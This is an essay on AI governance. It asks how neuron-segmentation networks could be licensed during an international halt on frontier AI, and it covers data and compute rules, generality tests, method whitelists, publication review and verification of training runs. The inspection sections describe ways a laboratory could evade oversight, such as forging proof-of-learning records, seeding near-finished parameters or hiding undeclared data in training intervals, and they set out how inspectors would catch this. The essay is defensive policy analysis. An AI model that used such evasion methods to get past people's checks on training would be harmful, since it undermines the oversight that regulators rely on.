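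Light and electron micrographs both show tissue, and neither is a source of language or code, so the safety argument gives no reason to treat them differently. Combining them has not produced a much more general model. Archit and colleagues judged that a single version of Segment Anything could not consistently improve results on both kinds of image, so they trained two, one for each.

Light microscopy can also supply labels that electron microscopy cannot. Antibodies make particular synaptic proteins glow in separate colours, and the LICONN team used about 13,650 synapses marked this way to train a network to find synapses without antibodies. The network scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. An electron-microscopy laboratory could obtain similar labels by imaging the same tissue with light first, but a strict rule might forbid training on them. Such a rule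 would also forbid training on protein barcodes, which expansion microscopy can read and which might reduce proofreading.

LICONN is also a reason to consider a higher compute cap. Its final network had 20 modules and trained for up to 30 days on 32 Nvidia V100 chips, taking about 8.8 million steps of 128 boxes each. If each layer had 32 feature maps, as in the estimate for the Theta network, one box would take 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP and the whole run 2.7 × 10^20. This is about 20 per cent of what the chips could have done at peak 32-bit speed, so the estimate is plausible. Counting 32-bit operations twice gives 5.4 × 10^20. The laboratory could therefore train this network only once under the cap of 10^21 FLOP suggested earlier. A cap of 3 × 10^21 would allow five runs and is still less than a third of the Monitored Threshold.

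Other groups combine expansion with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane of the sample at a time. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes one project that imaged a mouse olfactory bulb, expanded twofold, in ten days. The resolution was high enough to trace axons but too low for some dendrites and synapses, so samples would need to be expanded further.

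X-ray microscopy can image much thicker tissue than electron microscopy and so needs fewer slices, though Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as still emerging. Some laboratories already need networks for it, and the annotation service WEBKNOSSOS offers automated segmentation of both X-ray and electron-microscopy volumes. The electron-microscopy model of Archit and colleagues improved the segmentation of mouse cell nuclei in X-ray images, although it had not been trained on any. The rule would allow a laboratory to run such a network on X-ray data, but not to use X-ray labels to correct the network's mistakes.

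### Corrected labels, prompts and text

The LICONN team built up its labels in three rounds. People painted 162 pieces of neurite by hand to train a first network, which segmented a larger volume. People then joined fragments from that segmentation into 103 longer pieces, which they added to the training set for a second network. For the final network, they proofread 540 axons and 314 dendrites in the second network's output. The method Sheridan, Harris and Manor describe in *Bootstrapping Dense 3D Segmentations from Sparse 2D Annotations* needs even less human work. Software generates dense 3D labels from ten minutes of painting on 2D slices, and they report a thousandfold reduction in annotation.

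A rule that only people may make labels would stop both methods but prevent little. A label drafted by a network shows where one cell ends and the next begins, and it is a poor way to pass on anything else. This is true even if the drafting tool is Segment Anything, which Archit and colleagues found sped up the marking of nuclei in a fly larva's brain.

Training on a network's internal features is riskier than training on its label maps. In *SomaNet* (Khateri, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a teacher network fills in missing labels for cell bodies, and a student network learns from those labels and also learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features for each pixel. Both networks can start from DINOv2, a general vision model. With a general model as the teacher, a laboratory could use the same technique to transfer some of that model's abilities to a student trained only on tissue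 images. A licence could allow label maps from any source but treat training on another model's features as inheriting from that model.

Prompts for segmentation models are usually coordinates, not text. Segment Anything takes a point, a box or a rough outline, and Archit and colleagues computed such prompts from the ground truth. Class labels are also numbers. The LICONN team trained a network to sort voxels into five classes, including axons and dendrites, but the network received only the class numbers, not names such as "axon".

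Captions, by contrast, give a network language to learn from. None of the methods described here needs them to segment neurons, and the model trained with captions was the least accurate in the mitochondria test. A licence can therefore ban free text in training with little harm to segmentation, as long as it still permits coordinates and a fixed list of numbered classes.

### Three possible wordings

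Each of these rules applies to every stage of training, including stages that someone else carried out:

- **Electron microscopy only.** Training starts from random parameters and uses only electron micrographs of animal tissue, with labels for them.
- **Any microscopy of nervous tissue.** Training starts from random parameters and uses only microscope images of specimens that contain nervous tissue, with labels for them. The images may come from electrons, light or X-rays. Synthetic images qualify if their generator meets the same condition.
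- **The same, plus listed older weights.** Training follows the second rule, but may start from any file of parameters on a public list.

The second wording uses the phrase "specimens that contain nervous tissue" because a sample often includes other tissue. The male fly project, for instance, needed a network to distinguish muscle from nerve cord.

The rules cover earlier stages of training, but a laboratory could still fine-tune a model whose earlier training complied. Under all three wordings, it could start from SegNeuron, or from the trained neuron-segmentation networks that Mohinta and colleagues distribute with Catena, once it had confirmed that the only images used to train them were electron micrographs. The table shows how each wording would affect particular groups.

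| Group and method | Electron microscopy only | Any microscopy of nervous tissue | Plus listed older weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge and Janelia, Catena | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, SegNeuron | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Structural Neurobiology Lab, training on NISB | Shut out | Allowed if the generator qualifies | Allowed if the generator qualifies |
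| ISTA and Google, LICONN | Shut out | Allowed | Allowed |
| Laboratories training on X-ray volumes | Shut out | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tsinghua University, FGNet | Shut out | Shut out | Allowed if SAM 2 is on the list |
| University of Göttingen, Segment Anything for Microscopy | Shut out | Shut out | Allowed for nervous tissue if Segment Anything is on the list |
| University of Eastern Finland, SomaNet with DINOv2 | Shut out | Shut out | Allowed if DINOv2 is on the list |

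The main argument for a list of permitted general models is that they are already public. Governments can't recall them, so letting a neuroscience laboratory use one adds little to what anyone can do. The list should identify each file by a digital fingerprint and exclude models trained on captions or other text. It should also close on a fixed date, so that developers have no reason to train new general models in the hope of adding them.

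A list would conflict with the compute cap suggested earlier, which counts the compute used to train inherited parameters. The largest DINOv3 model exceeds that cap by itself, and Segment Anything probably does too, so listed files would need an exemption. The cap of 100 million parameters is less of an obstacle, because small versions of some general models fit under it and size made little difference in the mitochondria test. Inspectors would still find general image encoders inside licensed files, which would make it harder to prove that a network is narrow.

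On present evidence, the second wording is the best choice. It allows all the imaging methods, and the groups it excludes would lose an advantage over CAD that Li and colleagues measured at 10 per cent on one volume and under 5 per cent on four others. A laboratory could test whether this advantage depends on photographs by training SAM 2's encoder from random parameters on SegNeuron's 22 billion voxels. If it does, a regulator could adopt the third wording and put SAM 2 on the list.

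## Limiting architecture, outputs and new methods

Limits on size, compute and data leave two risks. The finished network might be useful for far more than tracing neurons, and the laboratory might discover a technique while building it that makes general AI cheaper or more capable. A regulator can check for the first risk by testing the network. The second needs separate rules, because a technique can spread through a published paper even if the network never leaves the laboratory.

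### Conditions on inputs and outputs

A condition on outputs could allow the network a fixed number of values for each voxel, synapse or pair of segments, and require the applicant to state what each value measures. This would be better than allowing only voxel labels, which is the simplest condition but, taken literally, would ban affinities, shape descriptors and the networks that find synapses or predict their neurotransmitters.

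The licence could limit inputs to microscope images, the current mask, and the coordinates of points or boxes. A ban on language components would exclude text encoders, vocabularies and anything that processes speech. An inspector can check this by reading the code that loads the network and listing its layers. Some common file formats for trained networks can carry executable code, so the licence should require a format that holds only numbers.

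A licence could also forbid the network to act on other software. Most segmentation networks already comply, because they return an array of numbers and a separate program determines how it is used. Flood-filling is a harder case because the network's output determines where the box moves next. If a laboratory replaced the fixed movement rule with a learned one, the licence could still restrict moves to neighbouring positions in the same volume. The condition need not stop staff from using an existing AI assistant to write code, because the MIRI draft preserves access to current AI applications.

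Banning or approving architectures by name would achieve little. The name "U-Net" covers both the small networks in BANIS and the network of about 860 million parameters in the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion, which has extra layers for text input. A ban on transformers would exclude some segmentation networks without making a network trained only on tissue any safer. Rules that specify properties, such as a fixed amount of computation per block and no memory between blocks except the mask, would be more useful.

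Conditions on a model's outputs are easy to undo. If a U-Net ends with 32 feature maps, the layer that turns them into three affinities may have only 99 parameters (32 × 3 weights and three offsets). Anyone with the model file can replace that layer and train the new one. How dangerous this is depends on what the remaining layers have learned, which can't be determined from the output format.

### The European test for general-purpose models

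The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a working legal test of generality under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because the Commission decided it could not list those tasks precisely, it presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Language counts most because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

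The facts can override the presumption in either direction. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it may still be general-purpose if it can do a wide range of them. The Commission's examples of the first case are models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit, that transcribe speech, increase the resolution of images or fill in damaged parts of them. These models are outside the rules if they can do nothing else well. Models that only play chess or simulate the weather are also outside the rules, but they don't meet the criterion because they generate neither language nor images from text.

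The two image-repair models are the closest to segmentation, since they also turn one image into another. The Commission is slightly inconsistent in treating them as meeting the criterion because they generate images, since the criterion mentions only images generated from text. The result is the same either way, and would be the same for a network that only segments neurons, even one trained with 10^24 FLOP. A network within the compute caps discussed earlier would use at most about a thirtieth of the Commission's limit and generate no language.

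The earlier, stricter draft presumed that any model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a law firm's summary. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smaller examples, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the law should cover.

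The test's main weakness for a segmentation licence is that it can miss general vision models. DINOv3, for example, outputs numerical features that are useful for many tasks. Because these features are neither language nor pictures, the test would not flag the model, however much compute its training took. Someone would have to notice this and argue for an exception.

The European rule on retraining is also too lenient for a halt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a laboratory retrained a chatbot to label voxels, and the chatbot's original training had used 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory could use up to 10^23 FLOP before the duties applied, and the model might retain its knowledge of language.

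These choices make sense for the AI Act, which mainly requires providers of such models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. The Act exempts models that a developer uses for research before placing them on the market. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority. If the Commission wrongly classes a model as narrow, the provider may not write some of the required documents, but the same mistake during a halt could allow the release of a general model. A segmentation licence could therefore ban any model that meets the language criterion and keep the principle that a large model can be narrow, but it should require narrowness to be measured directly.

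### Testing a finished network

When the EU's AI Office drafted the guidelines, it considered capability benchmarks "too immature" to classify general-purpose models reliably, but the Commission has left open the option of using them later. A regulator of segmentation models has an easier task, because it only needs to find out whether a network can do much that is unrelated to tissue, rather than rank models by general ability.

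A tester could first run the network on labelled tissue that the laboratory has not had access to, and measure the variation of information. This confirms that the file is the segmentation network in the application. Next, the tester would freeze the network and train a small readout layer on its internal features for unrelated tasks, such as sorting photographs by subject or recognising printed words. The same readout would go on two other networks for comparison: one with the same architecture but random parameters, and a small general vision model such as a distilled DINOv3. A generality score could then be

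g = (s − r) / (d − r),

where s is the accuracy of the segmentation network, r that of the random network and d that of the general model. If these were 18, 11 and 81 per cent, g would be 7 / 70 = 0.1. The random network is necessary because even random filters respond to edges and textures, which gives a readout something to work with.

A frozen readout can miss abilities that a little retraining would bring out. It also puts 3D networks at a disadvantage, because the tester has to repeat a flat photograph through the depth of the input block. As a second measurement, the tester would therefore retrain the whole network on the same tasks and count the labelled examples it needs to reach a set accuracy. If a network with random parameters needs 10,000 examples and the segmentation network needs 9,500, the earlier training helped very little. If the segmentation network needs only 500, it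 had already learned much of what the task requires.

Being able to outline objects in other images, such as hospital scans, should not count against the network. Being able to identify those objects, or read a word, would be better evidence of generality.

A regulator could test known networks to help choose the maximum score. SegNeuron learned only from electron micrographs, while FGNet contains SAM 2. If networks like SegNeuron score close to 0 and those like FGNet score much higher, the limit can go between them. If the scores overlap, the test doesn't distinguish the two kinds of network, and the regulator would have to rely on the data rule. Testing FGNet would be useful either way, because it would show how much of SAM 2's ability with everyday images remains after fine-tuning.

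The test takes little compute, but a low score is weak evidence unless the tester tried hard to raise it. Laboratories retrain often, so it seems enough to test each design and set of starting parameters once, rather than after every retraining. Scher suggests evaluating models for unexplained gains in capability, which could be a sign of restricted research. If a network segmented far better than others trained on the same labels with the same compute, a regulator would have reason to ask about its method.

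### What general AI gained from electron microscopy

Some methods developed for segmenting neurons have spread well beyond neuroscience. In 2012 the International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging held a contest to find neuronal membranes in electron micrographs of a fruit-fly larva's nerve cord. Contestants received 30 labelled images and had to label another 30. Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, won with a deep convolutional network that estimated the probability that each pixel belonged to a membrane, based on a small square of the image around it. The network beat the other entries by a large margin, and on one of the three measures, the share of mislabelled pixels, it also beat a second human annotator.

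The contest was an early success for deep learning, but the field did not depend on it. The same group had already won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. Later in 2012, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest to classify everyday photographs, and this result persuaded most computer vision researchers to adopt deep learning. That network built on decades of work on recognising handwriting and objects.

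There is a stronger case that the U-Net influenced general AI. Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg introduced it in 2015 and tested it on the same electron micrographs. It processed a whole image at once, in less than a second, whereas Cireșan's network had to repeat its calculation for every pixel. The U-Net also achieved a lower error. Training took ten hours on one graphics card with a peak speed of about 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so it used at most about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP. If each 32-bit operation counts twice, that is at most about one thirty-thousandth of the Monitored Threshold.

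Five years later, researchers at Berkeley used a U-Net, a network first tested on fly neurons, in the work that made diffusion models competitive. These models generate an image by removing noise from it step by step, and the U-Net estimates the noise. Stable Diffusion and many other image generators went on to use U-Nets in the same way.

That progress probably depended little on the electron-microscopy work. The U-Net extended the fully convolutional network, which Berkeley researchers had developed for everyday photographs and which already combined coarse and fine layers. Other groups published similar designs within about a year. By the end of 2022, researchers had shown that a transformer could replace the U-Net in a diffusion model without loss of quality, and several later generators used transformers instead. Without the U-Net, image generators might have arrived some months later.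 Leading language models would hardly have changed, because they use transformers, which came from research on machine translation.

Methods have mostly moved from general AI to segmentation, as transformers, Mamba, diffusion models and Segment Anything did. This suggests that allowing segmentation research carries a low risk, though one example of a method moving the other way is enough to show that the risk exists.

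### A list of approved techniques

The MIRI draft already contains a list of permitted techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist. The technical body would maintain the list and could change it, but any member of the Executive Council could veto a change. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would check that the training code uses only techniques on the list. The list also helps to detect violations, because Scher and colleagues regard a novel method in such a run as evidence of restricted research.

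The whitelist does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, so it would not affect the segmentation networks discussed so far. It would affect a laboratory that obtained a carve-out for a larger run, because the draft does not exempt carve-outs from the whitelist. The laboratory could have permission for the compute and still be unable to use shape descriptors if nobody had added them to the list.

A segmentation licence could apply its own list of permitted methods at every scale. If regulators froze the list at the start of a halt, they would not need to judge new methods, and an inspector could check the code against it. The harm to research would depend on the length of the halt, which Scher and colleagues think could last decades. A list frozen in 2014 would have excluded both the U-Net and flood-filling, the two designs used for all four large reconstructions.

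The effect of a list of permitted methods also depends on what it covers. Shape descriptors are a new training target for an old network, so a list of architectures would have allowed them, while one that also covered targets and loss functions would have excluded them. Either list should allow every technique published before the halt, including those from language models, because applying a known technique to neurons does not advance general AI.

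### Review before publication

Another option lets laboratories develop new methods but requires an official to review them before release. Scher lists this review and advance registration of research plans among the ways to monitor controlled research. There are precedents for holding back results. The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 its agencies can forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions. Biologists have also accepted limits voluntarily, agreeing at the 1975 Asilomar conference to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

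The U-Net shows how hard such a review would be. In 2015, an official would have seen a network for outlining cells that had trained for ten hours on one graphics card. Diffusion models, which later used the network to generate images, were then obscure, and nothing in the paper hinted at that use. An official who tried to predict the network's uses would probably have approved it.

Readers of the MIRI draft have suggested a test that may work better, which is to ask whether the reasons for expecting a method to succeed are specific to its field. Shape descriptors would pass because they rely on how a neurite's shape changes at a membrane, but the U-Net would fail because combining wide context with fine detail should help with almost any image. With this test, an official could have correctly flagged the U-Net without foreseeing diffusion models. The official would still face a hard decision,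 because withholding the U-Net would have denied it to hospitals and neuroscientists to delay image generators slightly.

Review would also take time, and the number of submissions could grow. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. A small laboratory with good AI assistants might then produce more new methods in a month than it now does in several years. If each method needed a ruling, the delays could effectively ban new methods.

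Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries of restricted research. A segmentation laboratory that found its new training method also worked on language models could use this channel instead of publishing the result or hiding it.

### Free research below a compute line

The third option would let laboratories invent and publish anything, provided their experiments stay below a compute limit. It is the easiest to administer, but the evidence against it is strong. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic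 progress dramatically.

This is less worrying for segmentation for two reasons. First, Scher cites industry reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and research finding that several of the most important innovations bring different gains at different scales. During a halt, nobody could legally run the large experiments needed to tell which ideas work at scale. Second, Barnett's catalogue concerns language models. If a data rule confines a laboratory to tissue data, it can learn that a method segments neurons better, but it can't test whether the method improves a language model.

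A compute threshold therefore protects much better when combined with a data rule. Even together, they would not have stopped the U-Net, which its inventors trained on microscope images with very little compute.

### Efficient and distributed training

Segmentation research would most often conflict with a research ban when it aims to improve efficiency. Laboratories want to process more tissue for less money, and a method that reduces the cost of training one network may do the same for others. The table applies the two versions of Article VIII to some plausible projects. Its entries are inferences from the article's general wording.

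| New method | Use to general AI | MIRI draft | Book's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training target based on the shape of neurites | Hardly any | Free | Probably free |
| Better rule for moving the flood-filling box | Hardly any | Free | Probably free |
| Faster 3D convolutions | Some, perhaps in video models | Probably free | Restricted if it makes frontier methods more efficient |
| Cheaper way to relate distant parts of an image | Possibly large, including in language models | Needs a ruling | Probably restricted |
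| Optimizer that needs half as many steps | Large | Restricted if the saving counts as dramatic | Restricted |
| Training across sites over ordinary internet connections | Large | Restricted if it would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities | Restricted |

The case in the last row could arise for innocent reasons. Suppose three universities each have eight H100s and a collection of human brain images that privacy rules forbid them to share. They could train one network together by exchanging parameter updates instead of images. The MIRI draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. The universities would therefore have a cluster of 24 H100s, above the limit of 16, and would break the hardware rules even if they used a known method. If they also invented a way to exchange updates less often, they would be doing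 the research that MIRI fears most, because such a method would help a covert project spread its training over many small sites. MIRI published a study in April 2026 on detecting illicit training of this kind. The universities could avoid both problems by renting chips in a single monitored data centre, if their privacy rules allowed it.

The rules are less clear for work inside one facility. Dong and colleagues studied ways of dividing training among chips across supercomputer nodes, and both texts count such methods as frontier methods. The MIRI draft would probably allow researchers to tune a known method for one segmentation network. The book's treaty might restrict the same work if its findings made training more efficient in general.

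### How strict the rules should be

The case for strict control starts from the risk that better algorithms will defeat the limits on compute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that compute caps cannot pause progress while data and algorithms improve. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would in about four years match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves now. MIRI's governance team argued in December 2025 that the rate may be as high as 60-fold a year when the goal is to match existing capabilities, which would shorten the four years to about 13 months.

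These rates come from a period when the AI industry was working at full effort. Scher speculatively estimates that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of the threefold annual rate, the same hundredfold gain would take about 42 years. Supporters of strict control could respond that, once most general research has stopped, licensed fields such as segmentation would produce a larger share of new methods and might also attract people whose real interest is general AI.

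Sudden advances are also a concern because they would leave regulators little time to respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for language models 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The transformer came from machine translation, which an official could easily have called a specific application. But translation researchers were already training networks on text, so their methods applied to language models almost immediately. This is a good reason to be strict about applications that use language, but a much weaker reason to restrict a laboratory that is allowed to train only on images of tissue.

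Opponents of strict control can point out that even the drafters think restricting research is normally a bad idea. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible collateral damage outside AI but accept that restrictions within it may have to be somewhat broad. Segmentation is a neuroscience tool, but it counts as AI under their definition, so they would accept more damage to it than to work outside AI. Vague rules could do more harm than the formal bans. Scher expects that penalties could include prison, and a doctoral student who is unsure whether a new optimizer is legal will probably drop the project.

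*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects more broadly that algorithmic improvements will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting capabilities. Supporters of a halt can answer that even a temporary delay is valuable. For segmentation, the two positions lead to similar policies, because a licence that keeps researchers working on narrow tools also channels development.

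The history supports light control with a few firm exceptions. Laboratories should be free to use any technique published before the halt, and to develop and publish new ones that depend on the properties of tissue or its images. They should need a ruling before releasing a new optimizer, a method for distributed training, or an architecture whose advantages would apply to almost any data. A 30-day limit on each review, like the one for training approvals in the book's treaty, would prevent it from becoming an indefinite ban. Under this rule, the U-Net would have needed a ruling and flood-filling might have, but shape descriptors and mean-affinity agglomeration would not.

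## Inspecting training runs and whole-brain processing

A halt agreement would not check compliance with most of the limits proposed so far. The MIRI draft lets anyone train a network without oversight if the run uses less than 10^22 FLOP, and the largest segmentation run described earlier used about a twentieth of that. A regulator who wanted to enforce a tighter compute cap, a parameter cap or a rule about training data would have to set up separate inspections.

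Chip monitoring would not help much either, because laboratories can train these networks on clusters well below the draft's limit of 16 H100s. Under the draft's formula, the 32 V100s that trained the network for LICONN, the light-microscopy method, count as about 4 H100s, and the 32 A100s that trained a flood-filling network for *AxonEM Dataset* count as about 10.

Segmenting a whole brain with the finished network is inference, so it doesn't count towards any training threshold, but it may need so many chips that the facility rule applies.

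### What an inspector would check

The MIRI draft's procedure for runs above 10^22 FLOP (Scher et al.) is a useful template. Inspectors get only supervised access to the training data. The draft requires this access to be logged and the data to be protected against copying, and it forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building. Those protections would matter for images of human tissue. The technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the laboratory may make during training. It can ask for checkpoints and can pause the run if the network shows worrying capabilities.

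For a segmentation licence, an inspector could adapt this into five checks:

- count the parameters in the saved file
- read the code that builds and trains the network
- look at the training images and labels
- compare the logged number of training steps with the declared FLOP
- repeat some or all of the training and compare the results.

Inspecting the training data is far more practical for a segmentation model than for a language model. At one byte per voxel, SegNeuron's dataset of 22 billion voxels would take up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Even a small sample is informative. If 5 per cent of the training blocks showed something other than tissue, an inspector who opened 100 random blocks would have a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95^100) of missing every such block.

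But a laboratory could pass the first four checks by presenting genuine brain images alongside a network it had trained on something else, so inspectors can only confirm that the network was trained on those images by repeating the training.

### Tying the parameters to the data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could cheat by training first on a private dataset, then on the approved one, and declaring only the approved one. The proposed remedy was proof-of-learning, a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The inspector retrains some of these intervals and rejects the record if the results differ too much from the saved checkpoints.

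Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records. A developer could, for example, choose "random" starting parameters that were already close to the finished network. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a stricter version called proof-of-training-data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every training example. A further hash combines these with a random number to make a seed.
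2. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of one example produces a completely different order, so the developer cannot arrange the data to steer the network towards a chosen result.
3. The developer trains the network, saves checkpoints, and gives the inspector the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The inspector recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting parameters and the order match it.
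5. The inspector tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the examples that the network had supposedly just seen. This memorisation fades gradually as training continues.
6. The inspector retrains any suspicious interval.

To judge a retrained interval, the inspector compares three sets of parameters: the checkpoint at the start (W₀), the developer's checkpoint at the end (W), and the inspector's own result (V). The reproduction error is

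distance(V, W) / average of distance(V, W₀) and distance(W, W₀).

Suppose both versions moved a distance of 10 from the start and ended 1 apart. The error would be 0.1, which might be ordinary hardware noise. If the developer had secretly included photographs and the versions ended 6 apart, the error would be 0.6.

Choi and colleagues tested the scheme mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, saving 18 checkpoints during training. When they joined two different runs together, memorisation of earlier examples ended abruptly where the runs met. But when they added 5 per cent undeclared computer code to one training interval of a model trained on web text, the memorisation test missed it, because an inspector can test only declared examples. Retraining the interval revealed the code. The memorisation and ordering tests used 1.3 per cent of the original training compute,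 excluding any retraining.

They presented the scheme as an opening proposal and did not prove that it was secure. It could miss a modest amount of data hidden in a few intervals. They also warned that the memorisation test might need adjusting for image models, which are often trained on a small dataset many times over. Most segmentation networks are trained this way, so by their later checkpoints they have already been through all the data several times.

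A segmentation inspector hardly needs the memorisation test, because segmentation runs are small enough to repeat in full. The test is meant to avoid retraining, since a government that repeated every large training run would need as much computing as all the developers combined. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s could repeat the LICONN run in about 32 hours, and a run at the suggested cap of 3 × 10^21 FLOP in about a week. Small 3D networks often use chips inefficiently, so the real time could be several times longer. However, every interval of a run starts from a saved checkpoint, so different machines can repeat the intervals simultaneously.

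Repeating the whole training run also resolves Choi and colleagues' worry that checking a random sample of intervals could miss hidden data. If a laboratory hides photographs in one of 18 intervals, an inspector who retrains three at random has a one-in-six chance of including that interval. Retraining all 18 will reveal the photographs unless their effect is smaller than the hardware noise.

Two features of flood-filling networks complicate reproducing a training run. First, Januszewski and colleagues trained theirs asynchronously. Each of 32 chips updated the shared parameters as soon as it finished a batch, so the order of updates depended on timing. A licence could require the chips to update together, or the laboratory to log the order of updates. Second, the network views the image through a moving box. The seed can fix the order of the training blocks, but a tiny rounding difference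 could occasionally send the box to a different place.

In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh made progress on hardware noise by reproducing training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. They calculated at a higher precision than the training needed, rounded the results, and recorded which way they had rounded borderline values. One of their test networks was an image classifier with 23 million parameters, about the size of a mid-range segmentation network. When a run can be reproduced exactly, an inspector doesn't have to allow for noise and would detect even a small amount of hidden data.

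A 2024 study examined chips that could report their own activity to inspectors. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on them in the year or so that followed, and thought secure versions would take another two to five years to develop. Their draft relies on people visiting the chips, and lists rerunning declared work as one permitted method of inspection.

For a segmentation licence, repeating the run from its seed also confirms that training started from random parameters, as two of the three data rules suggested earlier require. If a laboratory starts from an existing parameter file instead, the inspector needs that file's fingerprint and training record.

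### Two approval procedures

A segmentation laboratory would need approval under the agreement itself only if it obtained a carve-out for a very large run or if the Monitored Threshold fell. In either case, the two versions of Article IV would treat the laboratory quite differently.

The If Anyone Builds It treaty treats 30 days of silence as approval, whereas the MIRI draft treats silence as refusal. The MIRI draft also requires US and Chinese inspectors to sign and to be physically present at the training facility, and either can demand changes to the run.

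The proposals also differ on confidentiality. The authority in the book's treaty keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. The MIRI draft's technical body shares that information with both the United States and China so that each can check independently. Most connectomics groups publish their code and images anyway, but a hospital with patient data or a company with private software might object.

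Written approval makes most sense for large general models. If the authority were understaffed or flooded with applications, the 30-day rule would let runs go ahead that nobody had examined, and a dangerous model might be impossible to recall. A network trained only on images of tissue poses much less risk, and an inspector can examine it afterwards. Sending two inspectors abroad would also cost far more than training a small U-Net, which takes about a day on one graphics card. The 30-day rule therefore suits segmentation better, provided the regulator can withdraw a network that later fails inspection.

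A licence could allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without prior approval. The laboratory would register its seed before training and keep its checkpoints for inspection. Because the seed depends on every training example, registering it commits the laboratory to one dataset without revealing the images.

*Article IX* of the book's treaty provides for interviews with researchers in fields adjacent to restricted research. It also suggests placing permanent auditors in organisations that used to do AI research or whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. An anatomy department would rarely meet these criteria, but a company that builds both general AI and segmentation networks might.

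### The computing needed to segment a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse brain at 500 cubic millimetres, which makes 5 × 10^17 voxels at a resolution of 10 nanometres. If a network needed 10^6 FLOP per voxel, a round number chosen for illustration, the whole brain would take

5 × 10^17 × 10^6 = 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is 50 times the Monitored Threshold for training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they would need two years to do this much computation.

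Measurements of the compute used for segmentation are scarce, so estimates for large projects have to start from smaller tests. Dividing the totals from Januszewski and colleagues' zebra finch test by its 69 million voxels gives about 2 × 10^6 FLOP per voxel for the boundary-predicting network and 6.7 × 10^7 for the flood-filling network. The small BANIS U-Net needs between 0.6 × 10^5 and 1.2 × 10^5, depending on how its designers counted operations. The table applies these figures to a mouse brain and to a human brain, which has about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels at the same resolution.

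| Network | FLOP per voxel | Mouse brain, total FLOP | Mouse brain on 16 H100s | Human brain on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small U-Net (BANIS) | 0.6 to 1.2 × 10^5 | 3 to 6 × 10^22 | 1.5 to 3 months | 300 to 600 years |
| Illustration | 10^6 | 5 × 10^23 | 2 years | 4,800 years |
| Boundary-predicting, 2016 | 2 × 10^6 | 10^24 | 4 years | 9,700 years |
| Flood-filling, 2016 | 6.7 × 10^7 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 130 years | 320,000 years |

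These times are optimistic because they assume that the chips reach half their 16-bit peak, the network processes each region once, and neighbouring blocks don't overlap. Measured speeds are much lower.

In *Chunkflow*, Wu, Silversmith and colleagues (2019) ran a U-Net on images of mouse cortex. One Nvidia T4, a low-cost chip from 2018, processed 880,000 voxels a second at $0.11 per billion voxels. Each voxel measured 12 × 12 × 29 nanometres, about four times the volume of a 10-nanometre cube. A mouse brain contains 1.2 × 10^17 voxels of that size, so processing it on a single T4 would take 4,300 years and cost about $13 million. With 10-nanometre voxels, it would take 18,000 years and cost $55 million.

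*AxonEM Dataset* reports that one flood-filling pass over a cube of mouse cortex 30 micrometres on a side took 6.2 hours on 32 A100s. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would take about 420,000 A100-years, which roughly agrees with Sheridan and colleagues' estimate of 226 years on 1,000 graphics processors. After allowing for the difference between A100s and H100s, the A100 figure is about 60 times the chip time the table implies. The pass left out consensus and agglomeration, which would have added chip time.

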